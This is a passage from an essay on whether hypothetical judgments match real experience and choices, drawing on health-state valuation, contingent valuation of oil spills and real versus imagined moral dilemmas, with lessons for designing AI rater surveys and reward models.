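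Healthy people may also overlook *adaptation*, the changes by which patients learn to live with an illness. Some changes are practical, such as learning to use a stick or taking up a sport that is easier on the knees. Patients may also come to care about different things. They may even change the standard by which they judge their health, which researchers call *response shift*. For example, a woman of 80 might score her health at 85 out of 100 because she is comparing herself with her friends. A younger person would then give her health a lower score than she does, even if they both agreed about how well she could walk and sleep.

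### How badly people predict their own feelings

Psychologists have studied the same errors outside medicine as failures of *affective forecasting*, the prediction of one's own future feelings. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked junior academics how happy they would be after their tenure decision. They expected that being refused tenure would make them much less happy for years. But former junior academics who had been refused tenure were not significantly less happy than those who had received it.

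In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005), 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people carried handheld computers for a week and reported their mood when prompted at random moments. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy people, but healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to feel much worse. A sample of this size could have missed a modest difference, but not one as large as the healthy people expected.

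Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of the error in predicting feelings comes from the questions. Experimenters typically ask people how they will feel in general after an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and many people take this to mean how they will feel when they think about the loss. Later, the experimenters ask how they feel in general without mentioning the election. When Levine and colleagues repeated this procedure, people again overestimated their feelings, but they predicted them accurately when both questions were about feelings towards the event itself. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that many earlier experiments had used clear, matching questions and still found the error. Levine and colleagues then accepted that the error is real under some conditions, but still thought the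 usual procedure exaggerated it.

A healthy person may correctly predict how a blind person feels when thinking about blindness, yet be wrong about how the blind person's life feels most of the time. Raters who read a card describing a health state are asked to judge how life feels most of the time, but the card draws their attention to the moments spent thinking about the condition.

Adaptation is not always complete. In Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman's *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), often cited as evidence that people get used to almost anything, the 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents rated their happiness at 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for the comparison group. Later researchers tracked people for years before and after they became disabled. Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, found large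 drops in life satisfaction and little recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimated that people recovered about 30% to 50% of the drop. Healthy people are therefore often right to expect that a serious disability would make them less satisfied, and the dispute is about how much they overestimate the drop.

People may also be better at comparing events than at scoring any one of them. In *The Accuracy or Inaccuracy of Affective Forecasts Depends on How Accuracy Is Indexed*, Mathieu and Gosling (2012) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that people who predicted stronger feelings tended to have them, even where the average prediction was too extreme. Krabbe and colleagues' finding that patients and the public rank states similarly is consistent with this. AI developers who ask people to choose between two outcomes are relying on this more robust kind of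 judgment.

### Helping people to imagine better

Researchers can add detail to a description that is too thin, for example by naming the illness. In Peeters's analysis, patients and the public disagreed less when the description named the illness (0.18 standard deviations) than when it didn't (0.46), although only three studies left the name out. People who know the name can draw on what they have seen in friends and relatives. They may also draw on prejudices about the illness, which is one reason surveys avoid naming it.

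Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) compared two kinds of prompt in *Disability and Sunshine*. One asked people to think about the parts of life that a disability such as paraplegia would not affect. The other asked them to remember an upsetting event in their own lives and how their feelings about it had changed. Only the second prompt, which was about adaptation, made people rate life with the disability more highly. McTaggart-Cowan, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2011) similarly found that the public gave higher values to states of rheumatoid arthritis after learning how patients adapt to them.

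Both results fit the idea that people neglect adaptation, but higher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. People who have just heard how well patients cope may give higher ratings because they guess that the researcher wants them to. The same prompt could also make ratings of depression less accurate, since the public's ratings already seem too high. Researchers need to learn from patients whether the public's ratings are too high or too low before trying to correct them.

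Time to think seems to change ratings less. In *Effect of Reflection and Deliberation on Health State Values*, Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2019) had members of the public reflect on health states and discuss them with others, and the average values changed little. Discussion can reveal that someone has misread a description, but healthy people who have never had severe fatigue may not be able to tell each other what it is like.

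The most successful method largely replaces imagination with reports from people who have had the experience. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues asked female students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written, while others saw only a score for how much another student had enjoyed her date with him. Those who saw the score made errors about half as large, yet most of the women thought the photograph and profile would be the better guide. A second experiment, in which students predicted how they would feel about another student's assessment of their personality, gave similar results.

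These events were short and minor, and the informants were much like the people making the predictions. A report from one dialysis patient may be a poorer guide for someone who is older, lives alone or also has another illness. Averaging reports from many patients helps, provided the patients who answer are typical. Brazier and colleagues warn that the most severely affected may be unable or unwilling to take part, which would make a health state look better than it is. People with advanced dementia often cannot report on their lives, so researchers have to rely on carers.

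When no one has experienced a whole situation, researchers can still ask people who have experienced parts of it. For example, someone whose benefits an automated system wrongly stopped knows something about a tax office run by AI agents. But researchers can't borrow a correction from health research, such as raising all ratings of frightening situations, because healthy people are too gloomy about some illnesses and not gloomy enough about others.

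### Whose values should count

Many health systems prefer the public's ratings of an illness even when patients' ratings are available. According to *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, the EuroQol Group, which licenses the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, argues that taxpayers fund health care and should therefore decide how to value its benefits. Others add that patients have an interest in making their illness look serious. The Swedish agency that decides on drug subsidies, however, prefers ratings from people who have the condition, because they know it best.

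A stronger objection to using patients' values is that patients adapt to their condition. Helgesson and colleagues distinguish several kinds of adaptation. A paralysed cyclist may take up wheelchair aerobics, and other patients become more skilled at what they already did. Their lives have improved, and a healthy person who ignores this is making a mistake. But some patients stay content by wanting only what they can still have. If a man who loved hill walking scores his life at 0.9 because he has given up hope of walking, using his score would make a treatment that restored his legs look almost worthless, and he would lose priority because he had coped.

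*Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) compared how current and former patients valued life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reverse a colostomy, so the former patients had lived both with and without one. They gave life with a colostomy a lower value than current patients did. They may have been the better judges, or they may have forgotten how well they had managed. As in Paul's vampire case, having had the experience doesn't show which of a person's standards is right.

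The objection is also weaker than it seems, because it applies only to cures. A health system might use the public's values so that disabled patients' contentment doesn't weaken the case for curing them. But when deciding whether to pay for a drug that keeps paralysed people alive, that system would give their extra years less weight than they do themselves, because the public rates life with paralysis lower.

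Powell and colleagues put the dispute to 30 members of the British public, in six groups of five. Participants first imagined ten years in each of two states, one with mainly physical problems and one with mainly mental ones. They then saw how other members of the public had done on the same task and what patients had reported. Most participants found the states hard to imagine, and many were surprised that decisions about health care rely on such answers. One compared it to asking someone who doesn't own a Porsche what it is like to drive. They generally thought patients' answers were more accurate, though some worried that patients might exaggerate or have a stake in the result. People who had not just seen the public's mistakes might have been less critical.

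The Porsche comparison is a good argument about what an illness is like, but taxpayers can accept it and still claim the right to decide how much to spend on treatment. Many participants wanted to keep the public involved but inform it better, which would let patients supply the facts about their lives and let everyone set the priorities. Others wanted to average the answers, and one suggested giving the public half the weight and patients and carers a quarter each. Averaging would produce a single number, but anyone who thinks the public is mistaken about an illness has no reason to give its answer half the weight.

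## Putting a price on environmental disasters

Dialysis patients can correct a healthy person's idea of dialysis, but nobody can tell a household in Ohio how much it values an unspoiled bay in Alaska. Most American households will never visit the bay, and clean bays have no market price. Economists call the value people place on something they will never use its *passive-use value*. Researchers can't infer this value from what people buy or where they travel, so they have to ask. *Contingent valuation* is a survey method that describes a change and asks what people would pay for it. It is called contingent because the answers depend on the scenario described.

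Billions of dollars came to depend on this method after 24 March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Economists valued the lost recreation at only about $4 million. But in the same year a federal appeals court upheld compensation for lost passive use, and the State of Alaska paid for a survey to measure that loss.

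### The Exxon Valdez survey

Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, describe how they developed the questionnaire over 18 months, using six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then questioned 1,043 people across the United States face to face, with a response rate of 75.2%. Each interview took about 40 minutes:

1. The interviewer described the Sound and the spill, using maps, photographs and cards. The oil had killed an estimated 75,000 to 150,000 birds but threatened no bird species with extinction, and scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years.
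2. The interviewer proposed a programme to prevent a second such spill. For ten years, until all tankers had double hulls, two Coast Guard ships would escort each tanker through the Sound.
3. The interviewer explained that oil companies and households would each pay a one-time tax, and read out reasons other people had given for voting against the programme, such as having more important uses for the money.
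4. The person voted for or against the programme at a stated cost to their household, which the researchers had picked at random from $10, $30, $60 and $120. The interviewer then repeated the question with a higher amount for those who had voted yes and a lower one for everyone else.
5. The interviewer asked people why they had voted as they did and what they had been picturing. Those who favoured the programme only weakly could change their vote.

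When two designs seemed equally defensible, Carson and colleagues chose the one likely to produce a lower value. For example, they showed no photographs of oiled birds and counted "not sure" answers as "no".

Support fell from 67% at $10 to 34% at $120. A vote shows only whether someone would pay the stated amount, so the researchers had to estimate the actual amounts people would pay. For example, a person who votes yes at $30 and no at $60 would pay something in between. Assuming that everyone would pay only the lowest amount in their range gives an average of $53.60 per household, a lower bound if the votes are truthful. Fitting a smooth curve to the votes gives a median of about $30.

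The original report to the state multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households, roughly 91 million, to reach $2.8 billion. The same votes give $4.87 billion using the lower-bound average and $7.19 billion using the average from a more flexible curve. The median is close to the highest tax that a majority would accept, but an economist needs the average to add up everyone's loss.

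Exxon spent more than $2 billion responding to the spill and restoring the area, and settled for another $1 billion in damages. The Coast Guard later introduced a programme much like the one in the survey. An escort ship has since pushed away a tanker that had faulty steering and was about 100 feet from the rocks. This makes the scenario look realistic, but it isn't evidence for or against the price.

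The follow-up questions showed something the votes alone would have hidden: even after a long, carefully tested interview, many people were valuing a different spill or a different programme from the one described. About half of the respondents expected the next spill to do either more or less damage than the interviewer had said. A third thought the escort ships would prevent only some of the damage or none of it, and 18% volunteered that the oil companies should pay. Adjusting for all three raised the median from $30 to $48. Contractors who read one paragraph about a tax office run by agents probably make at least as many assumptions of their own, and developers will not know what those assumptions are unless they ask.

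### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon paid for its own research into the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) gave questionnaires to 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The questionnaires described ponds of waste oil where migrating waterfowl landed and died, and a plan to cover the ponds with wire nets. Each shopper read that the nets would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and wrote down the most their household would pay for the nets.

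This was a scope test. The average offer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The differences between the averages were small enough to be due to chance. The average offer per bird fell from 4 cents in the first group to less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

Critics of contingent valuation concluded that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which is much the same for any number of birds. Defenders replied that the questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so both numbers may have seemed negligible. But people who thought so had little reason to offer $80. A better defence is that shoppers spent only 10 to 12 minutes on the questionnaire, with no interviewer to help them.

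In a second experiment, Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers to value a programme that dealt with either small oil spills or all spills. Again, shoppers offered no more money for the larger programme. The question format had a far larger effect. When asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% of shoppers agreed, but when shoppers chose their own figure, only 3% offered that much. This looks like a *constructed preference*, one that people form while answering and that the question helps to shape. Some shoppers may have taken the $1,000 as a hint about what such programmes are worth.

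### What the expert panel required

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency writing the rules on compensation for oil spills, asked a panel of experts whether it could rely on such surveys. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow chaired the panel. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, accepted that checking a passive-use value against an outside fact is usually impossible. They concluded that researchers should at least show that the answers are consistent with one another. Their main recommendations were:

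| Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|
| Interview a random sample, preferably face to face | Postal surveys miss many people, and those who care most about the topic are more likely to reply |
| Ask for a vote at a stated cost | People rarely have to put their own price on a public good, and naming a huge sum is a free way to make a point |
| Ask what people would pay, not what compensation they would want | People are more likely to exaggerate the compensation |
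| Remind people of their other expenses and of similar places that remain unharmed | A household that pledges $50 for one bay may not have $50 for every other threatened place |
| Let people decline to vote, and ask everyone for their reasons | Some people have no view, and others may be voting on whether oil companies should pay |
| Check that answers respond to the size of the harm | Otherwise the amount may reflect general approval of the cause |
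| Repeat the survey with new samples at different times | Averaging reduces chance variation, and a clear trend would cast doubt on the result |

The advice about declining to vote also applies to people who rate AI responses. Arrow and colleagues note that close to a quarter of people choose "don't know" on most attitude questions when the interviewer offers it, but pick a side when it isn't offered. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a *non-attitude*. Contractors who must choose between response A and response B can't say they have no opinion, so the reward model learns from their guess as if it were a preference.

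The panel also opposed asking the same person to value harms of several sizes. Someone who has just offered $20 to save 2,000 birds will see that saving 200,000 should be worth more and raise their next answer. The survey would then pass the scope test even if the person had ignored the number of birds in their first answer.

Arrow and colleagues concluded that a survey meeting these conditions was reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point in assessing damages, but they did not think it could settle the amount. They also proposed that the government value a few standard oil spills, so that respondents in later surveys could say whether a new spill was worse than Standard Spill A or closer to B. Market researchers had found that people are better at judging how much they want one product relative to another than at saying how much they would pay.

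### How much sensitivity is enough

Other surveys have passed the scope test, including two large in-person studies from 1994 that used extensive visual aids. The US government commissioned the best-known recent example after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when a BP well released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. In 2013 and 2014, interviewers asked 3,656 adults about a programme that would prevent another such spill in return for a one-time tax of between $15 and $435. Some heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

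Support fell as the tax rose, and at every tax level more people voted for the programme when they had heard the longer list. The lower-bound estimate of average willingness to pay was $136 per household for the shorter list and $153 for the longer one. Multiplying the higher figure by 112.6 million households gives $17.2 billion. In 2016 BP agreed to pay $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources.

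Adding the dolphins, corals and other animals raised the average by only 12.5%. That might be reasonable if people cared mainly about the marshes and birds, or if most of them wanted to prevent any large spill whatever it killed. It might also mean that they barely took in the extra harm. The votes don't show which explanation is right.

The total also depends heavily on the people who voted yes at the highest tax. They made up 28% of the votes at that level, and counting them at $435 each accounts for about $122 of the $153. If many of them would have refused to pay a real bill, the true average could be far below this "lower bound". This is a realistic worry, given the Georgia shoppers who accepted a price of $1,000.

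Desvousges, Mathews and Train argued in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (2012) that a statistically significant difference may still be too small. They could judge the size of the difference in only three studies, and thought it inadequate in all three. One of the three had passed the usual scope test. Its researchers replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) that the critics had misinterpreted their survey.

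The critics prefer an *adding-up test*. Suppose people would pay $40 to clean up a river and, if the river were already clean, another $25 to clean up a lake. They should then pay $65 for both. *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015) reports such a test on a package of water-quality improvements. The amounts people said they would pay for the parts did not add up to the amount for the whole package. The researchers concluded that either the answers were untruthful or people's real preferences do not fit standard economic theory.

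This test is more demanding than a scope test because it predicts amounts, but its result can depend on the statistical method. Whitehead (2017), in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*, reanalysed the data with other common methods and found no significant difference between the whole and the sum of its parts in two of three new estimates. But Whitehead also thought the data were poor, and poor data can hide a real difference. The critics replied with a list of twelve mistakes, and Whitehead has accepted one of them.

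Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, favours measuring *scope elasticity*, the percentage change in what people would pay divided by the percentage change in the harm. If the harm doubles and people would pay 20% more, the elasticity is 0.2. This makes surveys easier to compare, but researchers still have to decide whether 0.2 is sensible for birds or for dolphins. Contingent valuation remains controversial after thousands of studies, according to an OECD review. The economist Jerry Hausman, one of its longest-standing critics, called it "hopeless" in 2012.

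### Saying yes and paying

*Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would do or pay and what they actually do or pay. Researchers can measure it when they can sell the thing in question. Arrow and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment in which people said they would pay significantly more for membership of an environmental organisation than they paid when given the chance. In a study of two Montana rivers, people were more likely to promise a donation than to make one, but the promised and actual donations were of similar size. The bias in that study was mostly in whether people said they would donate, and a yes-or-no vote relies on the same kind of answer.

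The bias varies even for familiar goods. In three experiments with deer-hunting permits in Wisconsin, it was 25%, 33% and zero, according to the foreword to a later edition of the study by Desvousges and colleagues. A reanalysis of a study of strawberries found that people overstated how many they would buy, sometimes by as much as 50%. Hunters and shoppers know these goods well, so the results may be a poor guide to errors in valuing a distant bay. The variation also makes the bias hard to correct. Arrow and colleagues doubted that any automatic correction was possible and recommended cautious survey designs instead.

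Economists have since concentrated on making answers *consequential*. Suppose a programme is worth $100 to a household. The household gains by voting yes if the tax is $65 and by voting no if the tax is $135. Exaggerating could only leave it paying more than the programme is worth to it. The argument works if people care about the outcome, think their answer might influence the decision and expect to pay if the programme goes ahead. The Deepwater Horizon team therefore wrote to every sampled address on official government paper, stressing that the study mattered for policy, and the questionnaire explained that the government had not yet decided on the programme.

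This gives people a reason to be honest about what they want, but someone who had never thought about the Gulf before the interview may honestly report a preference they formed only minutes earlier. The river and lake survey that failed the adding-up test had also used procedures meant to encourage truthful answers. The argument is weaker still for people who rate AI models. Their choices can change a model's behaviour, but a contractor who votes to halt a country's tax refunds won't have their own refund delayed. People may also claim more courage in an imagined moral dilemma than they would show in a real one.

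### Repeating the survey with new people

The Exxon Valdez results were steady over time. Three surveys in Dayton and Toledo, Ohio, over a year gave statistically indistinguishable results, and a national survey with the final questionnaire two years later gave almost the same estimates as the original. Economists who repeated a different survey after five years found that the average had changed, but the difference was no longer significant once they allowed for factors that affect what people would pay.

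Such repeats show that the result wasn't an accident of timing, but not how stable each person's answer is, because an average can stay the same while some people raise their answers and others lower them. They also don't rule out a shared mistake, since the Georgia shoppers might well have offered $80 for 2,000 birds again two years later.

### Using these checks on AI raters

A scope test is especially useful before developers train a model on judgments of strict cases. If raters react the same way to an error that delays 2,000 families' refunds and one that delays 200,000, the reward model will learn to ignore the number. It may then give similar scores to agents that cause very different amounts of harm.

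Showing raters both numbers side by side would correct which outcome they rate as worse, but not how much worse. Suppose 95% of raters prefer delaying 2,000 refunds to delaying 200,000. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a difference in reward of about 3. If 95% also prefer delaying 199,000 refunds to delaying 200,000, the difference is still about 3, because the formula treats agreement between raters as strength of preference.

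A developer could instead borrow the method of randomly assigning the tax. Each rater would see one version of the tax office case, in which halting the overpayments delays refunds for 100, 10,000 or a million families, and would say whether the agent should halt them. The share saying yes at each number would show roughly how many delayed refunds people will accept to stop the overpayments. Raters should also be able to answer "I don't know", and afterwards say how long they assumed the delay would last, because someone who pictured a day was judging a different case from someone who pictured a year. The Exxon Valdez survey had the same problem, since half the people in it pictured a different spill.

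## Moral dilemmas on paper, in virtual reality and in real life

Delaying some families' refunds so that a state stops overpaying others is a moral trade-off. Psychologists have studied such trade-offs for decades, mostly by asking people about stories. The best known is the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people say they would pull the lever, but most say they would not push the man.

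Almost nobody who answers has faced either choice. Researchers have since put people into versions of these dilemmas in virtual reality, and into milder ones with real money or electric shocks, so we can now compare what people say with what they do.

### How researchers vary a vignette

Researchers find out which details of a vignette matter by giving randomly assigned groups versions that differ in only one detail. If the groups answer differently, that detail is the likely reason.

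The trolley problem on its own can't show why people answer as they do. As Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out in *Beyond Trolleyology*, saving the five means both breaking a rule against killing and acting instead of doing nothing. Someone who leaves the lever alone may respect the rule or may simply dislike intervening. People with strong psychopathic traits are more willing to sacrifice the one, probably because killing him bothers them less, not because they care more about the five.

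Gawronski and Ng separate these motives by using four versions of each story. In one story, a hospital director has to decide what to do about a student volunteer with a contagious virus. The table adds made-up percentages to show how the arithmetic works:

| What the director could do | What the virus does to other people | Would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Give the student a drug that stops the virus spreading but will kill her | Kills children and old people | 44% |
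| Give her the same drug | Causes severe stomach cramps | 14% |
| Send her home for treatment that will save her, at the risk of spreading the virus | Causes severe stomach cramps | 79% |
| Send her home for the same treatment | Kills children and old people | 49% |

Making the virus deadly raises support for the drug by 30 points and lowers support for sending the student home by 30 points, so consequences decide 30% of the answers. When the costs of acting outweigh the benefits, support is 14% if a moral rule forbids the action and 49% if a rule requires it. Rules therefore decide another 35% of the answers, which is half of those that consequences don't decide. The last 35% come from people who would act, or not act, whatever the version. The 14% who support acting even when it is forbidden and the costs outweigh the benefits are in this group, so the other 60% of the group prefer to do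 nothing.

The tax office case has the same flaw as the trolley problem, because response A intervenes and response B leaves things as they are. A developer could add a version in which another copy has already halted the refunds and the agent must decide whether to restart them. A rater who wants the agent to leave things alone in both versions is probably not weighing the families' interests.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) ran the *Moral Machine*, an online survey that showed visitors pairs of pictures in which a self-driving car with failed brakes would kill one group or another. The groups differed in up to nine ways, including their size, age, sex and apparent social status, whether they were crossing the road legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The site collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. A computer combined the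 features at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one by comparing how often visitors spared characters with and without it, averaged over the other features. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. But the visitors were choosing between cartoon figures, and unlike real drivers, they knew for certain who would die.

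### When the money and the shocks are real

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave volunteers in Cambridge £20 each, which they could spend to protect a stranger from painful shocks. Each volunteer first met the stranger and felt a mild sample shock. In each of 20 rounds, the volunteer could pay part of £1 to weaken the stranger's shock or the full £1 to cancel it. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by up to ten, so someone who never paid could leave with £200. Volunteers watched the stranger's hand react on what appeared to be a live video link, but the stranger worked for the researchers and the videos were recordings of earlier shocks.

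Volunteers facing real shocks kept more money at the stranger's expense than people who imagined the choice said they would. Of 26 people who only read a short description, 7% said they would keep any, and the average amount was £1.53. All 20 people who did the real task kept some, and the average was £12.52. Disbelief probably doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers had excluded four others who doubted the set-up, and the 15 who believed in it most firmly still kept £11.75 on average. When the researchers described the task to 88 other people, 74% expected volunteers to protect the stranger more when the shocks were real than when they were imaginary.

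The format may explain part of the difference. People who read the short description said whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. In the real task, volunteers could compromise in each of 20 rounds. They spent about 37p a round on average, which made the shock milder and may also have eased their consciences.

FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imaginary task more lifelike in three steps. One group read a longer description. Another worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. A third also met the stranger and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and all further shocks were imaginary. People kept more money at each step, and the third group kept about as much as the volunteers in the real task.

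This is surprising, because the third group had no more at stake than people who read one paragraph. FeldmanHall and colleagues had suggested that real money overrides people's scruples, yet imaginary money had the same effect once the situation was detailed enough. This is encouraging for research on strict cases, where researchers can add only detail. But the third group had only 15 people. They may also have treated the task as a game, whereas volunteers in the real task were accepting another person's pain, so similar amounts could have come from different motives.

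A second experiment came closer to the trolley problem. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. After 20 seconds a machine would give the five a very painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the researchers revealed this only afterwards. 16% of the students let the five take the shock. Among 83 students who only read about the choice, 34% said they would.

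All the students had also answered ten written dilemmas like the trolley problem. Their answers predicted what the second group said about imaginary mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (a ratio of 1 would mean no link). For the real mice, the ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Two of the researchers later calculated that the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one for imaginary mice, and an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 1.74, in a reply to critics titled *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019). The experiment could therefore have missed a weak link. The students were also unsure whether they were hurting anything. On average they saw a 55% chance of no shock, although most felt very uncomfortable and only 12 were certain there would be none.

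Later work did find a link between hypothetical answers and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2025), 794 people decided whether two volunteers or a third would receive a real, painful shock. Their written answers from two weeks earlier predicted these choices "moderately", according to the paper, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026), 301 people chose whether a trolley on a screen would destroy more or fewer of other participants' one-dollar bonuses. Those who had consistently minimised deaths in imaginary dilemmas four or five years earlier were about 13 percentage points more likely to minimise the lost bonuses every time. Any link is notable given the long delay and the difference between losing a dollar and dying.

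A single act is also hard to predict. In the experiment with 794 people, participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain out fairly. Bostyn reports that someone's first decision "told us nothing" about the second. This is possible even though two thirds of people repeated their choice, because if 80% choose the same option each time, 68% will repeat themselves by chance. If people's own behaviour is so little help in predicting what they do minutes later, we shouldn't expect a questionnaire to be much better.

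### Realistic stories can mislead too

Since detail brought imaginary choices closer to real ones, a familiar setting might do the same. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, tested this by presenting one dilemma in three settings. In the outlandish one, a man can divert a train from five people to one. In the realistic one, the same man can press a button during a television game show, which saves five contestants' winnings but costs another contestant theirs. The real one was a laboratory quiz, where the researchers threatened to take £10 from each of five players unless someone pressed a button to take it from a different player.

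Gold and colleagues tested whether it matters who has the button. In the train story, more people thought Peter should act if he was a passenger than if he was out for a walk by the tracks. In the game show story, more thought he should act if he was in the audience than if he was a contestant. In the real quiz, 67% of observers who took a side thought a player should press the button, and 47% thought an audience member should. This difference was in the same direction as in the far-fetched train story and the opposite direction from the believable game show story.

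Gold and colleagues suggest that imaginary deaths and real losses both stir people's emotions, but an imaginary quiz does not. The evidence is weak, because only 91 observers took a side and the difference was barely significant. Still, a developer who made the tax office story more ordinary could not assume that the answers were more accurate.

The Covid-19 pandemic brought a life-and-death dilemma into ordinary life. In January 2021, Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, asked 140 people in France to consider one of two stories. Half imagined running a hospital department that was short of oxygen and were asked whether they would take a tank from one critically ill Covid patient to save five others. The other half read about scarce antibiotics after bacteria had contaminated a city's water. Participants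 found the Covid story more realistic, but the two groups gave much the same answers.

People's answers depended more on whether they thought the plan would work. The story stated that the five patients would be saved, but readers rated the likelihood of this at an average of only 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 6. In a second experiment, with 320 students, some versions guaranteed success and ruled out alternatives such as moving patients to another hospital. Students who read these versions were more willing to take the oxygen or the antibiotics.

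These readers had replaced the stated facts with their own guesses, like the Americans who pictured a different oil spill from the one described. A developer who describes the tax office to raters would probably do better to rule out such guesses than to make the office feel lifelike.

### What a headset adds

In virtual reality, people can see the trolley coming and act with their own hands, and nobody gets hurt. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. Patil and colleagues (2014) found that 40 participants sacrificed one person to save several in 95% of virtual dilemmas and 76% of written ones. The gap can be much larger in the footbridge dilemma. Francis and colleagues (2016) found that 70% of people in a headset pushed the man, while only 10% of those who read the story said they would. When Maćkiewicz and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison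 with a modified virtual scene and text, just over half pushed in the headset, and 18% of readers approved of pushing.

Like the real mice, the headset makes people more likely to harm the one. Many researchers infer that it reveals what people would really do. This is plausible if the headset supplies relevant information. It shows where the five workers are standing and how little time they have, which readers of a written dilemma have to imagine. In an experiment by Terbeck and colleagues (2021), people in a headset tended to explain their choice by what would happen to the people involved, while readers tended to explain theirs by what would happen to themselves. However, when Maćkiewicz and colleagues added sights and sounds to make the consequences of doing nothing more vivid, people pushed no more often.

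The headset might instead just agitate people. Heart rates rise more in virtual reality than on paper, but agitation seems to have no consistent effect on choices. Navarrete and colleagues (2012) found that more agitated people were less likely to sacrifice the one person, while Patil and colleagues found that they were more likely to. Paramedics and fire commanders stayed calmer than untrained people on the virtual footbridge but pushed about as often.

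Carron and colleagues mention a third possibility, that people in a headset behave as they would in a video game. Some results seem to fit this. In a virtual interrogation of a terrorist, people resorted to physical torture far more than they did on paper. In a driving simulation, about 70% were willing to sacrifice themselves to save five to seven pedestrians, which is easy when the death is only virtual. But in a smaller study of 15 people, nobody sacrificed themselves.

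Behaviour in a virtual scenario may also have nothing to do with values. Samuel and colleagues (2020) gave drivers two seconds to avoid five pedestrians. Even when the way round was clear, only 62.5% avoided them. The others were presumably too slow or confused, since no moral principle favours hitting five people when the driver could steer onto an empty stretch of road.

Researchers could test the first explanation by describing to readers everything the headset would show them. If the readers' answers then matched those of people in the headset, the original difference probably came from the information each group had. The Cambridge experiment offers some support for this explanation, because a longer written description alone made people's answers more like the real choices.

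Rankings seem to depend much less on the medium than percentages do. Sütfeld and colleagues (2019) gave people traffic dilemmas as text, on a screen and in a headset. Participants preferred to save the young over the old in all three, and the format made little difference. This result supports the Moral Machine's finding about age, but doesn't show how many drivers would swerve.

### A survey that matched real votes

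Vignettes have matched real decisions best where people also make the real decision from a written description. Some Swiss municipalities used to let their citizens vote by secret ballot on individual foreigners' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's characteristics, such as origin, age and occupation. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) gave a survey sample from the same population similar descriptions of imaginary applicants, then compared how much each characteristic mattered in the survey and in the votes. The estimates from the best design, in which people judged two applicants side by side, were within about two percentage points of the real effects on average.

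The survey probably worked because it left out little of the real situation. Real voters had also read a few lines about a stranger, with no time pressure, no money to gain and nobody watching. Someone rating an agent's written plan may be in a similar position to an official who will later approve such plans from a file. A rater who imagines being in the tax office, with colleagues waiting and angry families on the telephone, is more like the people in Cambridge who read one paragraph about electric shocks.

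The survey matched votes in which Swiss citizens had been much more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from richer European countries. A survey that reproduces this uncomfortable pattern is accurate about how people vote, but it doesn't show who deserved citizenship.

### Whether behaviour is the right test

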